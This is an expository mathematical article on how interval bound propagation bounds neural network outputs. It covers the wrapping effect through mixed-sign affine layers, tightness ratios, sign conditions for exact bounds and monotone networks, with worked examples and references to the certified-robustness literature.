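# How box bounds widen through affine layers with mixed-sign weights

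## What does an affine layer do to a box of inputs?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes guaranteed limits on a neural network's outputs when each input can lie anywhere within a given range. It starts with one interval per input and works through the network layer by layer, computing for each neuron an interval that contains every value the neuron can take. This takes little compute, but in deep networks the intervals are often far wider than the range of values the network can produce, because layers with mixed-sign weights widen them.

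A feed-forward network alternates affine layers with activation functions. An affine layer maps a vector x to Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. Each entry of the result is the value of one neuron, and the number of neurons is the layer width. In a fully connected layer, every neuron depends on every entry of x. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends only on a small patch of the image and shares its weights with neighbouring neurons, but the map is still affine. The number of inputs to a neuron is its fan-in. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, calculate this as k² times the number of input channels for a kernel of size k, so a 3×3 kernel over 64 channels has a fan-in of 576. The activation function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves other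 values unchanged. In a classifier, the last affine layer gives one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an input can make a trained classifier fail. In the usual model of such an attack, each input coordinate can change by at most ε, so the possible inputs form a box (a product of intervals, one per coordinate) centred on the original input.

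Searching the box can find a bad input, but it can't rule one out unless the search is exhaustive. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the example of a handwritten eight. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, found no misclassification at ε = 0.1 after 200 iterations and 10 random restarts, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation that the same network classifies as a two. Exhaustive search is rarely practical. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, by Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), an attacker can swap the words of a film review for similar ones, and the median review in the data set has 10³¹ variants.

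The alternative is to compute a set guaranteed to contain every possible output and check that set. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other score, no input in the box can change the prediction. A failed check may mean that the network is vulnerable or that the bounds are too wide, and *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that certification need not distinguish the two. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) show a small network in which the wrong class's score minus the right one's is at most −0.3, so the network is robust on the whole box. The proof still fails because the IBP upper bound on that difference is 0.6.

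### The interval rule

One neuron in an affine layer has the value y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where each input xⱼ ranges from a lower end lⱼ to an upper end uⱼ. The term wⱼxⱼ is largest at uⱼ if wⱼ is positive and at lⱼ if wⱼ is negative, because multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends of an interval. The inputs vary independently, so all the terms can reach their maxima together, and the maximum of y is the sum of those maxima plus b.

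For a whole layer, let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix W with its positive entries set to zero. The ends of the new intervals are

u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

Shi and colleagues use the rule in this sign-split form. Gowal and colleagues prefer to describe a box by its centre c = (l + u)/2 and its box radii r = (u − l)/2, half the length of the interval in each coordinate. (The full length, u − l, is the box width, which has nothing to do with layer width.) In these terms the rule becomes

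c′ = Wc + b

r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix of the absolute values of W's entries, taken one by one.

The two forms agree. Substituting u = c + r and l = c − r into the formula for u′ gives u′ = (W⁺ + W⁻)c + (W⁺ − W⁻)r + b. Here W⁺ + W⁻ is W, and W⁺ − W⁻ is |W| because subtracting W⁻ makes the negative entries of W positive. So u′ = Wc + b + |W|r, and the same substitution in the formula for l′ gives l′ = Wc + b − |W|r.

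In centre–radius form, the bias shifts the box without changing its size. Reversing the sign of a weight can move the centre but leaves every radius unchanged. At the first layer, where every input radius is ε, the radius of each output is ε times the sum of the absolute weights in its row, as in *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training* (Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues, 2019). Uncertainty in one input therefore never cancels uncertainty in another.

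A small layer with mixed signs shows the rule at work. Let x₁ lie between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 5, so that the centre is (1, 3) and the radii are (1, 2), and let the layer compute

y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1

y₂ = −x₁ + 3x₂

In sign-split form, we get the upper end of y₁ by multiplying the weight 2 by the upper end of x₁ and the weight −1 by the lower end of x₂, then adding the bias, which gives 2·2 − 1 + 1 = 4. The lower end is 2·0 − 5 + 1 = −4. For y₂, the lower end is −2 + 3·1 = 1 and the upper end is −0 + 3·5 = 15. In centre–radius form, the new centre is (2·1 − 3 + 1, −1 + 3·3) = (0, 8) and the new radii are (2·1 + 1·2, 1·1 + 3·2) = (4, 7). Both calculations give the intervals [−4, 4] and [1, 15].

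### Why the rule is exact for one layer

For a single affine layer acting on a box, IBP's bounds on each output coordinate are exact, even though the absolute values discard the weights' signs. A neuron reaches its upper bound when each input is cⱼ + rⱼ where its weight is positive and cⱼ − rⱼ where its weight is negative. This point is a corner of the box, so it is a permitted input. The opposite corner gives the lower bound, so no narrower interval could contain all the neuron's values.

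Gowal and colleagues define each new IBP bound as the true minimum or maximum of one neuron over the previous box, and the matrix formulas are a quick way to compute it. The formulas give the exact value because the inputs in a box can vary independently and the weights are fixed. A different rule applies when two uncertain quantities are multiplied, as in the attention scores that Jia and colleagues bound.

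In the example, the four corners of the input box go to these outputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | −4 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

All four bounds appear in the table, so neither interval is too wide. But y₁ reaches its maximum of 4 at the input (2, 1), where y₂ is at its minimum, and y₂ reaches its maximum of 15 at (0, 5), where y₁ is at its minimum. The output box still contains the point (4, 15), which the layer could produce only from the input (4.8, 6.6), well outside the permitted range.

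### What the new box leaves out

The true set of outputs in the example is a slanted parallelogram with an area of 40. The box around it has an area of 112, so nearly two thirds of the box consists of output pairs that no input can produce. Each interval is correct on its own, but the box omits the fact that y₁ tends to fall as y₂ rises.

Rotating a square by 45 degrees shows how box bounds widen. The square starts with its sides parallel to the axes and ends up standing on one corner. This rotation is an affine map with weights of size 1/√2, one of them negative. The smallest upright box around the rotated square touches it only at the square's four corners, leaving an empty triangle in each corner of the box. The radii of this box are √2 times the original ones, as the rule predicts, because the absolute weights in each row add up to 2/√2 = √2. The box therefore has twice the area of the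 square, although the rotation preserves area. In *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, Rump and Kashiwagi use this as their simplest example of what goes wrong with boxes, whose sides always lie parallel to the axes.

Interval analysts call this the wrapping effect. Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, describes it as the overestimation that comes from enclosing a set in another set of a given simple shape. After one step, the overestimation is only in the corners of the box, and the range of each separate output is still exact. The corners matter once a further affine layer combines those outputs, because that layer's bounds are computed from the whole box, including the corners that no input can reach.

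The same problem can arise before the first layer if the inputs do not fill a box. A network that processes text represents each word by a vector, so the permitted substitutes for a word are a few scattered points. Jia and colleagues have to enclose those points in a box before IBP can start. Before enclosing them, they apply a trainable linear map, which can rotate and stretch the word vectors so that a box fits them better.

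ReLU is easier to bound because it never decreases as its input grows, so the interval [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. An interval entirely above zero stays the same, one entirely below zero shrinks to the single value 0, and one that straddles zero loses its negative part. The intervals in the example become [0, 4] and [1, 15]. Since ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, it turns a box into another box and creates no new empty corners. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the resulting box doesn't record which inputs lead to which outputs.

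IBP repeats these two steps, starting each one from the box the previous step produced. Mao and colleagues call the final result the layer-wise box and compare it with the optimal box, the smallest box that contains every output the network can produce. They define tightness, τ, as the radius of the optimal box divided by the radius of the layer-wise box, coordinate by coordinate. Its inverse, 1/τ, is the excess factor, the ratio of the computed interval's width to the optimal width. For one affine layer applied to a box, the two boxes coincide and τ is 1, but with more layers τ can fall well below 1.

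### Cost and origin

The centre–radius form requires two matrix products per affine layer, Wc and |W|r, while the sign-split form requires four. ReLU is easier to apply to the interval's endpoints, so Gowal and colleagues switch between endpoints and the centre–radius form, which adds a slight overhead. Bounding a whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice on ordinary inputs. On their small network for handwritten digits, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with training against attacks, and two minutes with a method based on a tighter relaxation.

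The arithmetic is much older than its use in deep learning. *Interval analysis theory and applications* (2000) reports that vectors of intervals already appeared in a paper by Sunaga, which drew little notice until Moore wrote the first book on the subject. In *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, Rump (1999) represented intervals by midpoints and radii so that computers could do all the calculations with ordinary matrix routines. He found that this can make the radii up to 1.5 times too large. The overestimate does not occur in an affine layer, where only one factor of each product is an interval and the two forms of the rule agree exactly.

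Early programs for verifying networks used interval arithmetic to reduce the work for exact solvers, according to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). The current use of IBP dates from 2018, when Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, adapted abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that tracks sets of values instead of single values. Shi and colleagues credit them with the first use of interval bounds to train a certifiably robust network, and credit Gowal and colleagues with making the approach more effective. Some papers call the same computation the Box domain or interval analysis.

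Gowal and colleagues concede that IBP's bounds are often loose for an arbitrary network, and Alsubaihi and colleagues call them extremely loose for deep ones. But the bounds take only two forward passes, so they can be computed at every step of training, and training can push a network towards weights for which they are tight. IBP also works on networks that are too large for the alternatives. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on downscaled ImageNet photographs and had to report its guarantees from IBP alone, because a complete solver was too slow. The guarantees were weak, leaving 93.87% of the test images unproven, compared with 99.9% for a classifier that guesses.

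## Where is the cancellation between positive and negative weights lost?

Suppose the first layer of a network copies an input x into two neurons, h₁ = x and h₂ = x, and the second layer computes y = h₁ − h₂. The output is always zero. If x lies between −1 and 1, IBP gives both h₁ and h₂ the interval [−1, 1]. Over that box, h₁ − h₂ ranges from −1 − 1 = −2 to 1 − (−1) = 2, so IBP gives y the interval [−2, 2], which is twice as wide as the interval for x.

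The interval [−1, 1] is exact for each hidden neuron, and [−2, 2] would be exact for their difference if they varied independently. But h₁ and h₂ always have the same value, so the pair stays on one diagonal of the square that IBP works with. Interval analysts call this the dependency problem. *Exact bounds on the amplitude and phase of the interval discrete Fourier* (2022) traces it to the rules of interval arithmetic, which don't track dependence and so treat two related quantities as if they filled their whole box.

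Partial cancellation has the same effect. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of adding 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where each variable lies between −1 and 1. The x and y terms cancel, so the sum is 2 + z and lies in [1, 3]. Interval arithmetic bounds the first expression by [−2, 4] and the second by [−3, 5], then adds the two intervals to get [−5, 9], which is seven times as wide as the true range.

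### Two layers that undo each other

The loss also occurs in layers that look harmless one at a time. Let a network compute

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and y₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

Both layers have the same weight matrix, (1/√2)[[1, 1], [1, −1]], which is its own inverse, so the network returns its input unchanged. If both inputs have radius ε, the optimal output box also has radius ε. The absolute weights in each row add up to √2, so IBP multiplies the radii by √2 at each layer, giving √2ε after the first and 2ε after the second.

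The extra ε in the bound on y₁ comes from x₂. This input reaches y₁ with weight ½ through h₁ and −½ through h₂, so its two contributions cancel. But IBP bounds the second layer using only the radii of h₁ and h₂, which include the size of x₂'s contribution but not its sign, so it adds ½ε and ½ε instead of subtracting one from the other. Geometrically, the box after the first layer includes the corner h₁ = h₂ = √2ε, which the network could reach only with x₁ = 2ε.

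### The two radius formulas

To separate this effect from that of the activation functions, Mao and colleagues study deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with nothing in between. They prove that for a network with matrices W₁, …, W_L and a vector ε of input radii, the two boxes have the same centre and the following radii:

optimal radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

layer-wise radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

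The first formula follows from the one-layer rule alone, because a stack of linear maps is a linear map with matrix M = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁. The rule is exact for one layer, so the smallest box around the outputs has radius |M|ε.

The second formula follows by induction. After one layer, the radius is |W₁|ε. If it is |W_m| ⋯ |W₁|ε after m layers, the next layer multiplies it by |W_{m+1}|, which gives the formula for m + 1 layers. The centres agree because both methods apply the network to the centre of the input box. Biases would shift both centres equally.

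The optimal and layer-wise formulas differ only in when they take absolute values. The optimal formula multiplies the matrices first, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. The layer-wise formula takes the absolute values before any multiplication, so no terms can cancel. Merging two neighbouring layers into one matrix before applying IBP would restore the cancellation only between those two layers. In a network with activation functions, the matrices can't simply be multiplied together, because a nonlinear step separates them.

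### Sums over routes

For two layers, the entry of W₂W₁ connecting input j to output i is the sum over hidden neurons k of (W₂)ᵢₖ(W₁)ₖⱼ. Each term is a path product, the product of the weights on the route from j through k to i. With more layers, the sum runs over routes that pass through one neuron in each hidden layer. Three hidden layers of 100 neurons give a million routes between each input and each output.

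The optimal radius uses the absolute value of the sum of these path products, and the layer-wise radius uses the sum of their absolute values. By the triangle inequality, the first can't exceed the second. For one input and one output, let P be the sum of the positive path products and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The input's true influence is |P − N|, but IBP uses P + N. The difference is twice the smaller of P and N, so it is zero when either is zero and largest relative to the true influence when the two are nearly equal.

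Adding a second layer after the small layer from the previous section, y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and y₂ = −x₁ + 3x₂, shows both cases. The second layer computes z₁ = y₁ + y₂ and z₂ = y₁ − y₂, with no ReLU in between.

| Output | Input | Path products | Absolute value of the sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | x₁ | 2 and −1 | 1 | 3 |
| z₁ | x₂ | −1 and 3 | 2 | 4 |
| z₂ | x₁ | 2 and 1 | 3 | 3 |
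| z₂ | x₂ | −1 and −3 | 4 | 4 |

With input radii of 1 and 2, the optimal radius of z₁ is 1·1 + 2·2 = 5, and its layer-wise radius is 3·1 + 4·2 = 11. For z₂, both radii are 3·1 + 4·2 = 11. The same hidden box therefore gives a loose bound on z₁ and an exact bound on z₂.

IBP uses the hidden box's corner (4, 15) to bound z₁ from above, but the first layer cannot output that point, so the bound is 19 when the true maximum is 13. The bounds on z₂ are exact because they use the corners (4, 1) and (−4, 15), which are both real outputs of the first layer. An unreachable corner widens the final box only if a later layer's weights make IBP use it to compute a bound.

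### The link to path norms

The sum of absolute path products also appears in research on how well networks generalize. In *Hidden Synergy*, Biswas (2024) writes the 1-path-norm of a network as the sum of all entries of |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|. This norm equals the sum of the layer-wise output radii of a deep linear network when every input radius is 1. With ReLU between the layers, the norm is an upper bound on that sum, because ReLU never widens an interval.

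The 1-path-norm bounds a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. Here an input change is measured by its largest absolute coordinate, and an output change by the sum of the absolute changes in all outputs. *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (2020) proves the bound for networks with one hidden layer and shows that it is at least as tight as the product of the layers' separate norms. For every layer except the last, that norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row.

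The IBP bound therefore lies between the true sensitivity and the product of norms. IBP ignores the signs along a path but keeps the sizes of the weights, so a large weight followed by a zero contributes nothing. The product of norms multiplies the largest row sums of successive layers, even if no path connects them. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) gives an extreme example, a network whose path norm is zero while the product of its norms grows as M², where M sets the size of its weights. One such network has a hidden neuron with an incoming weight of M and an outgoing weight of zero, and another hidden neuron with the reverse.

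The two bounds coincide if, within each hidden layer, all rows have the same absolute sum g. Such a layer turns a box whose radii all equal r into one whose radii all equal gr, so the growth factors of successive layers multiply. Biswas builds networks with this property because the path norm then takes almost no computation and can serve as a penalty during training.

### Tightness and the excess factor

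For output i of a deep linear network, the two radius formulas give the tightness of Mao and colleagues as

τᵢ = (|W_L ⋯ W₁| ε)ᵢ / (|W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε)ᵢ

wherever the denominator is positive. By the triangle inequality, τᵢ lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, z₁ has a tightness of 5/11 and an excess factor (1/τ) of 2.2, while both are 1 for z₂. The two layers that undo each other have a tightness of ½ in both coordinates. For y = h₁ − h₂, the tightness is 0 and no finite excess factor exists, because the optimal radius is zero.

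Tightness can depend on the shape of the input box. If only x₁ varies, the tightness of z₁ is 1/3, the ratio in the first row of the table, and if only x₂ varies, it is 2/4. If both vary, τ is the average of these ratios, weighted by each input's share of the layer-wise radius. Enlarging every input radius by the same factor doesn't change τ, since the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

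Rescaling a layer doesn't affect tightness, because multiplying all of its weights by a nonzero number c multiplies every path product by c and both radii by |c|, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Shi and colleagues use "tightness" for the width of the layer-wise box, which does change with the scale of the weights. By the ratio, a narrow box can be very loose if the set of true outputs is much narrower.

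Multiplying one hidden neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves every path product, and therefore both radii, unchanged. Scaling only the incoming weights can change tightness. In the example, doubling y₁ alone gives z₁ = 2y₁ + y₂, with an optimal radius of 5 and a layer-wise radius of 15, so the tightness of z₁ falls from 5/11 to 1/3. Tightness changes because the doubling scales only the paths through y₁, whereas rescaling a whole layer scales every path equally.

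### Turning a box repeatedly

Interval analysts met this problem, which they call the wrapping effect, when computing how sets of points move over time, long before anyone applied IBP to neural networks. Krukowski and colleagues identify it as the cause of IBP's loose bounds. The matrix for a turn through any angle θ has the rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), so the turn widens the box by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ|. This factor is 1 for a quarter turn and reaches its maximum of √2 for the 45-degree turn in the previous section.

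*Covers for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang, 2026) works through Moore's classic example, in which every point circles the origin at a constant speed. A square 0.1 wide makes one full revolution in eight turns of 45 degrees. If the result is enclosed in a new upright box after every turn, the width grows by a factor of √2 each time and ends at 0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6. The true square is back where it started, still 0.1 wide, so the final box is 16 times too wide.

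Smaller steps widen the box more, as Krukowski and colleagues note of methods that follow a system through time. Over a full revolution, four quarter turns don't widen the box at all, eight turns of 45 degrees widen it by a factor of 16, and 360 turns of one degree widen it by a factor of about 480. As the steps shrink towards zero, the factor approaches e^(2π), or about 535. Each of these sequences can be treated as a deep linear network, with one layer per turn, that computes the identity function. The tightness of the bounds therefore depends on how a network divides a function among its layers.

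### Applying one matrix many times

When every step uses the same matrix A, the optimal radius after k steps is |Aᵏ|ε and the layer-wise radius is |A|ᵏε. The spectral radius ρ of a matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, and over many steps the powers of the matrix grow or shrink by about this factor per step. The true set therefore scales by about ρ(A) per step, and the box by about ρ(|A|). The box's factor can't be smaller than the true set's, because every entry of |Aᵏ| is at most the corresponding entry of |A|ᵏ. For the turned square, ρ(A) is 1 and ρ(|A|) is |cos θ| + |sin θ|.

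Revol gives an example in which the true values settle down and the boxes explode. It is a digital filter that computes each new value from the previous two:

xₙ = 1.8xₙ₋₁ − 0.9xₙ₋₂ + input

Here A = [[0, 1], [−0.9, 1.8]]. Its eigenvalues are complex with absolute value √0.9, so ρ(A) is about 0.949 and any initial uncertainty shrinks toward zero. Taking absolute values turns −0.9 into 0.9 and raises the spectral radius to about 2.208. In Revol's experiment, the first value x₁ lies between 1 and 1.1, and each input signal lies between 9.95 and 10.05. Individual runs of the filter settle near 14, but the interval for xₙ is 117 wide at step 10, more than 300,000 wide at step 20 and about 10³³ wide at step 100.

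A spectral radius ρ(|A|) below 1 prevents this explosion. As Revol recounts, Mayer and Warnke showed that the boxes then converge to a fixed box that doesn't depend on the starting one. But the boxes can still become looser relative to the true set. For example, multiplying the filter's matrix by 0.4 lowers ρ(|A|) to about 0.88 and ρ(A) to about 0.38. If no new uncertainty enters, the box and the true set both shrink, while the excess factor still grows by an average factor of about 2.3 per step, the same rate as without the rescaling.

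### The worst case for orthogonal layers

An orthogonal matrix preserves the Euclidean length of every vector, so a stack of orthogonal layers never stretches the true set of outputs, but IBP can still widen the box at every layer. The squared entries in each row of an orthogonal n × n matrix sum to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the entries in a row therefore sum to at most √n, with equality only if every entry is ±1/√n.

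Matrices with this property in every row are scaled Hadamard matrices. A Hadamard matrix has perpendicular rows whose entries are all 1 or −1. *On orthogonal matrices maximizing the 1-norm* (Banica, Collins and Schlenker, 2009) proves that the absolute values of the entries of an n × n orthogonal matrix add up to at most n√n, with equality only for a Hadamard matrix divided by √n. The matrix used in the two layers that undo each other is the n = 2 case.

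An n × n Hadamard matrix with n > 2 can exist only if n is a multiple of 4. It is an old conjecture that one exists for every such n, and mathematicians had verified this up to n = 664 when Banica and colleagues wrote. Where no Hadamard matrix exists, the maximum sum of absolute entries is below the general bound, though not necessarily by much. For n = 3, Banica and colleagues show that the sum is at most 5, compared with the general bound of 3√3 ≈ 5.20.

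If all the input radii are equal, each layer of this kind multiplies the layer-wise radius by √n, so L layers multiply it by n^(L/2). The product of the layers is orthogonal, so the optimal radius is at most √n times the input radius, however many layers there are. It is also at least the input radius, because the absolute values in a row of Euclidean length 1 add up to at least 1. The excess factor of a stack of orthogonal layers is therefore at most n^(L/2). A stack reaches this limit if L is even and every layer is the same symmetric scaled Hadamard matrix, because each pair of layers then multiplies to the identity. With 64 neurons per layer, two or four such layers return the input unchanged, but IBP widens the box by a factor of 64 after two layers and 4,096 after four.

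Orthogonal matrices can come close to the worst case for a single layer without this special structure. Krukowski and colleagues calculate that the absolute values of the entries in a row of a large random orthogonal matrix add up to about 0.8√n on average.

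## Which weight signs make the box bounds exact?

Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if, for every input box, the output box that IBP computes layer by layer is the optimal one. They prove in Lemma 3.3 that a two-layer linear network is propagation invariant exactly when, for every input and every output, the products of the weights along the paths between them are either all non-negative or all non-positive.

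The proof uses the triangle inequality from the previous section, which is an equality for a given input and output only when no two paths between them have weight products of opposite sign. If this holds for every input-output pair, |W₂W₁| equals |W₂||W₁|, so the radii agree for every input box. If it fails for one pair, a box in which only that input varies makes that output's interval too wide.

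### From non-negative weights to sign flips

Networks without negative weights meet the condition at any depth, because taking absolute values changes nothing. But negative weights can be harmless too. Half of the eight weights in this network are negative:

h₁ = x₁ − 2x₂ and h₂ = −3x₁ + x₂

y₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = −h₁ + h₂

The table lists its path products, followed by those of an altered network in which y₂ = −h₁ − h₂.

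| Output | Input | Path products | Absolute value of the sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | x₁ | 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| y₁ | x₂ | −4 and −1 | 5 | 5 |
| y₂ | x₁ | −1 and −3 | 4 | 4 |
| y₂ | x₂ | 2 and 1 | 3 | 3 |
| altered y₂ | x₁ | −1 and 3 | 2 | 4 |
| altered y₂ | x₂ | 2 and −1 | 1 | 3 |

The original network meets the condition for all four pairs, so its bounds are exact. Changing one weight's sign violates the condition for both pairs that involve y₂. If both input radii are 1, IBP gives y₂ a radius of 7 in both networks because the absolute weights are the same, but the true radius drops from 7 to 3.

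Replacing x₂, h₂ and y₂ by their negatives makes all the weights in the original network positive. The network becomes h₁ = x₁ + 2x₂, h₂ = 3x₁ + x₂, y₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ + h₂. Every propagation-invariant linear network whose weights are all non-zero can be made positive in the same way, by flipping the signs of some inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. The derivation below is not from Mao and colleagues' paper, but for two layers it needs only their lemma.

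1. Flip every hidden neuron that has a negative weight to the first output. This reverses the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together, so no path product changes, and all weights into the first output are now positive.
2. Each path product from an input to the first output now has the same sign as the path's first weight. By the lemma, these path products agree in sign, so each input's outgoing weights are all positive or all negative. Flip the inputs whose weights are negative, and the whole first layer is positive.
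3. Each path product to any other output now has the same sign as the path's last weight. These also agree, so each output's incoming weights are all positive or all negative. Flip the outputs whose weights are negative, and no negative weight remains.

The converse holds because flipping the sign of an input or output flips the sign of every path product between a given input-output pair, so products that had the same sign still do.

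The result extends to deeper networks, where all routes between an input and an output must have path products of the same sign. This includes routes that differ in only one hidden neuron, so every two neighbouring layers must pass the two-layer test. The flips for two pairs that share a layer can be made to match, because the signs in that layer determine its flips up to reversing all of them at once. Mao and colleagues note that the condition becomes stricter with depth because more terms have to agree.

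### Monotone functions

The flips divide the inputs into two groups. If ReLU or another non-decreasing function follows each hidden neuron, raising the inputs in one group and lowering those in the other can move each neuron's value in only one direction. The network is therefore monotone in each input, non-decreasing in those of one group and non-increasing in those of the other.

The bounds also stay exact with ReLU because all neurons reach their extreme values at the same two opposite corners of the input box. IBP computes each output's upper bound as if the hidden neurons could take whichever extremes push that output highest, and in these networks one of the two corners produces that combination.

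### How many signs are free?

The restriction is also visible in the end-to-end matrix W₂W₁, where a 2×2 block of entries connects any two inputs to any two outputs. Mao and colleagues show in Theorem 3.4 that the network is not propagation invariant if the product of the four entries in such a block is negative, assuming that every hidden neuron has non-zero weights from both inputs and to both outputs.

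To prove it, suppose the network is propagation invariant and pick any hidden neuron. Each of the four path products through that neuron has the same sign as the corresponding entry of W₂W₁. The product of all four path products contains each of the neuron's four weights twice, so it is a square and must be positive. The product of the four entries of W₂W₁ is therefore positive.

In the worked example, the original network has the end-to-end matrix [[5, −5], [−4, 3]], whose entries multiply to 300. The altered network has [[5, −5], [2, 1]], whose entries multiply to −50, so its box bounds can't be exact.

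The assumption that the weights are non-zero, which the 2024 version of the paper worded more loosely, is essential. Let h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂. The four end-to-end weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so their product is negative. The bounds are still exact because only one path with a non-zero product connects each input to each output, so nothing can cancel. Zero weights can thus allow exact bounds with sign patterns that would rule them out in a fully connected network without zeros.

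But a non-negative product doesn't guarantee exact bounds. For the two layers in the previous section that undo each other, the end-to-end matrix is the identity, so the product is zero, but the tightness is only ½.

Mao and colleagues show that when all weights and all entries of the d × d end-to-end matrix are nonzero, the signs of one row and one column determine the rest, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. Counting flips gives the same number. Each entry's sign depends on whether its input and its output are flipped, which makes 2d choices, but one is redundant because reversing all of them leaves the matrix unchanged. With d = 10, 19 of the 100 signs are free, and only about one sign pattern in 2.4 × 10²⁴ is possible.

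### How rare is exactness at random?

If each weight is independently positive or negative with equal probability, as in the usual symmetric random initializations, the condition rarely holds in wide layers. With d₁ hidden neurons, each input–output pair has d₁ path products. These use different weights, so their signs are also independent. They are all positive with probability 2^(−d₁) and all negative with the same probability. The pair therefore satisfies the condition with probability 2^(1−d₁), which is 1 in 512 for 10 hidden neurons and about 1 in 10¹⁹ for 64.

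A fully connected network with N neurons, including inputs and outputs, has 2^N choices of flips. Flipping every neuron changes no weight, so each sign pattern that flips can produce comes from exactly two choices, which leaves 2^(N−1) patterns. M weights have 2^M possible sign patterns, so a random one makes the network exact with probability 2^(N−1−M). A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs is exact with probability 1/8. With ten of each, there are 30 neurons and 200 weights, and the probability is 2^(−171), or about 1 in 3 × 10⁵¹. Chance alone will almost never make a network of that size exact, though Mao and colleagues find that training with IBP brings networks close to exactness.

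### What can monotone networks represent?

Requiring non-negative weights in a ReLU network is more restrictive than requiring monotonicity alone. ReLU is convex, meaning its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, and adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, point out that such a network can't approximate every monotone function, whatever its size. Their example is √x on [0, 1], which every such network misses by at least 1/8 somewhere. If the network's error were below 1/8 at both 0 and 1, then at x = 1/4 convexity would keep its value below 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, so it would miss √(1/4) = 1/2 by more than 1/8.

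Non-positive weights don't limit ReLU networks to convex functions. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) prove that ReLU networks with only non-positive weights and at least four layers can approximate any monotone function. Flipping the signs of hidden neurons can turn non-positive weights into non-negative ones. This changes nothing else in a linear network, but in a ReLU network it also replaces each flipped neuron's ReLU with its reflection −ReLU(−x), which is concave and cuts off positive values instead of negative ones. Flipping every second layer therefore gives an equivalent network with non-negative weights and alternating convex and concave activations. Together, these activations can cut off a function both above and below to produce a step, and the proof builds its approximation from such steps. All path products in such a network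 have the same sign, so IBP bounds it exactly. Exact bounds therefore require fully connected networks to be monotone, but not convex.

The way a network builds a step matters for the bounds. Consider a ramp that is 0 for x below 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ReLU networks that compute it are

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and its nested version, 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), both have the true range [0, 1]. IBP bounds the difference of two ReLUs by [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], which is three times as wide as the true range. In the nested version, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2], subtracting it from 1 gives [−1, 1], the outer ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], and the final subtraction gives [0, 1] again. The nested version has two negative weights on its only path, so the product of the weights along that path is positive. *Expressivity of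 ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses sums of such nested steps to prove that a finite ReLU network can represent any monotone piecewise linear function of one input with exact IBP bounds.

With two inputs, approximation is still possible, but exact representation can fail. Because max(x, y) is nondecreasing in both inputs, its exact range on a box follows from two corners. The usual network for it computes y + ReLU(x − y), where y has one path with weight 1 and another with weight −1. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but IBP gives an upper bound of 2. The tightest convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately gives 1.5. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) has exact bounds on every box, even with that tighter relaxation.

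Monotone networks can also need far more neurons than unrestricted ones. Mikulincer and Reichman study networks whose neurons output 1 when their input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With non-negative weights, four layers of these neurons can approximate any continuous monotone function on the unit cube. But for one monotone function of d inputs, derived from a graph problem, networks with non-negative weights need a number of neurons exponential in d even to keep the error below ½. Networks with unrestricted weights can approximate the same function to any fixed accuracy with a number of neurons polynomial in d.

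### Can IBP certify functions that aren't monotone?

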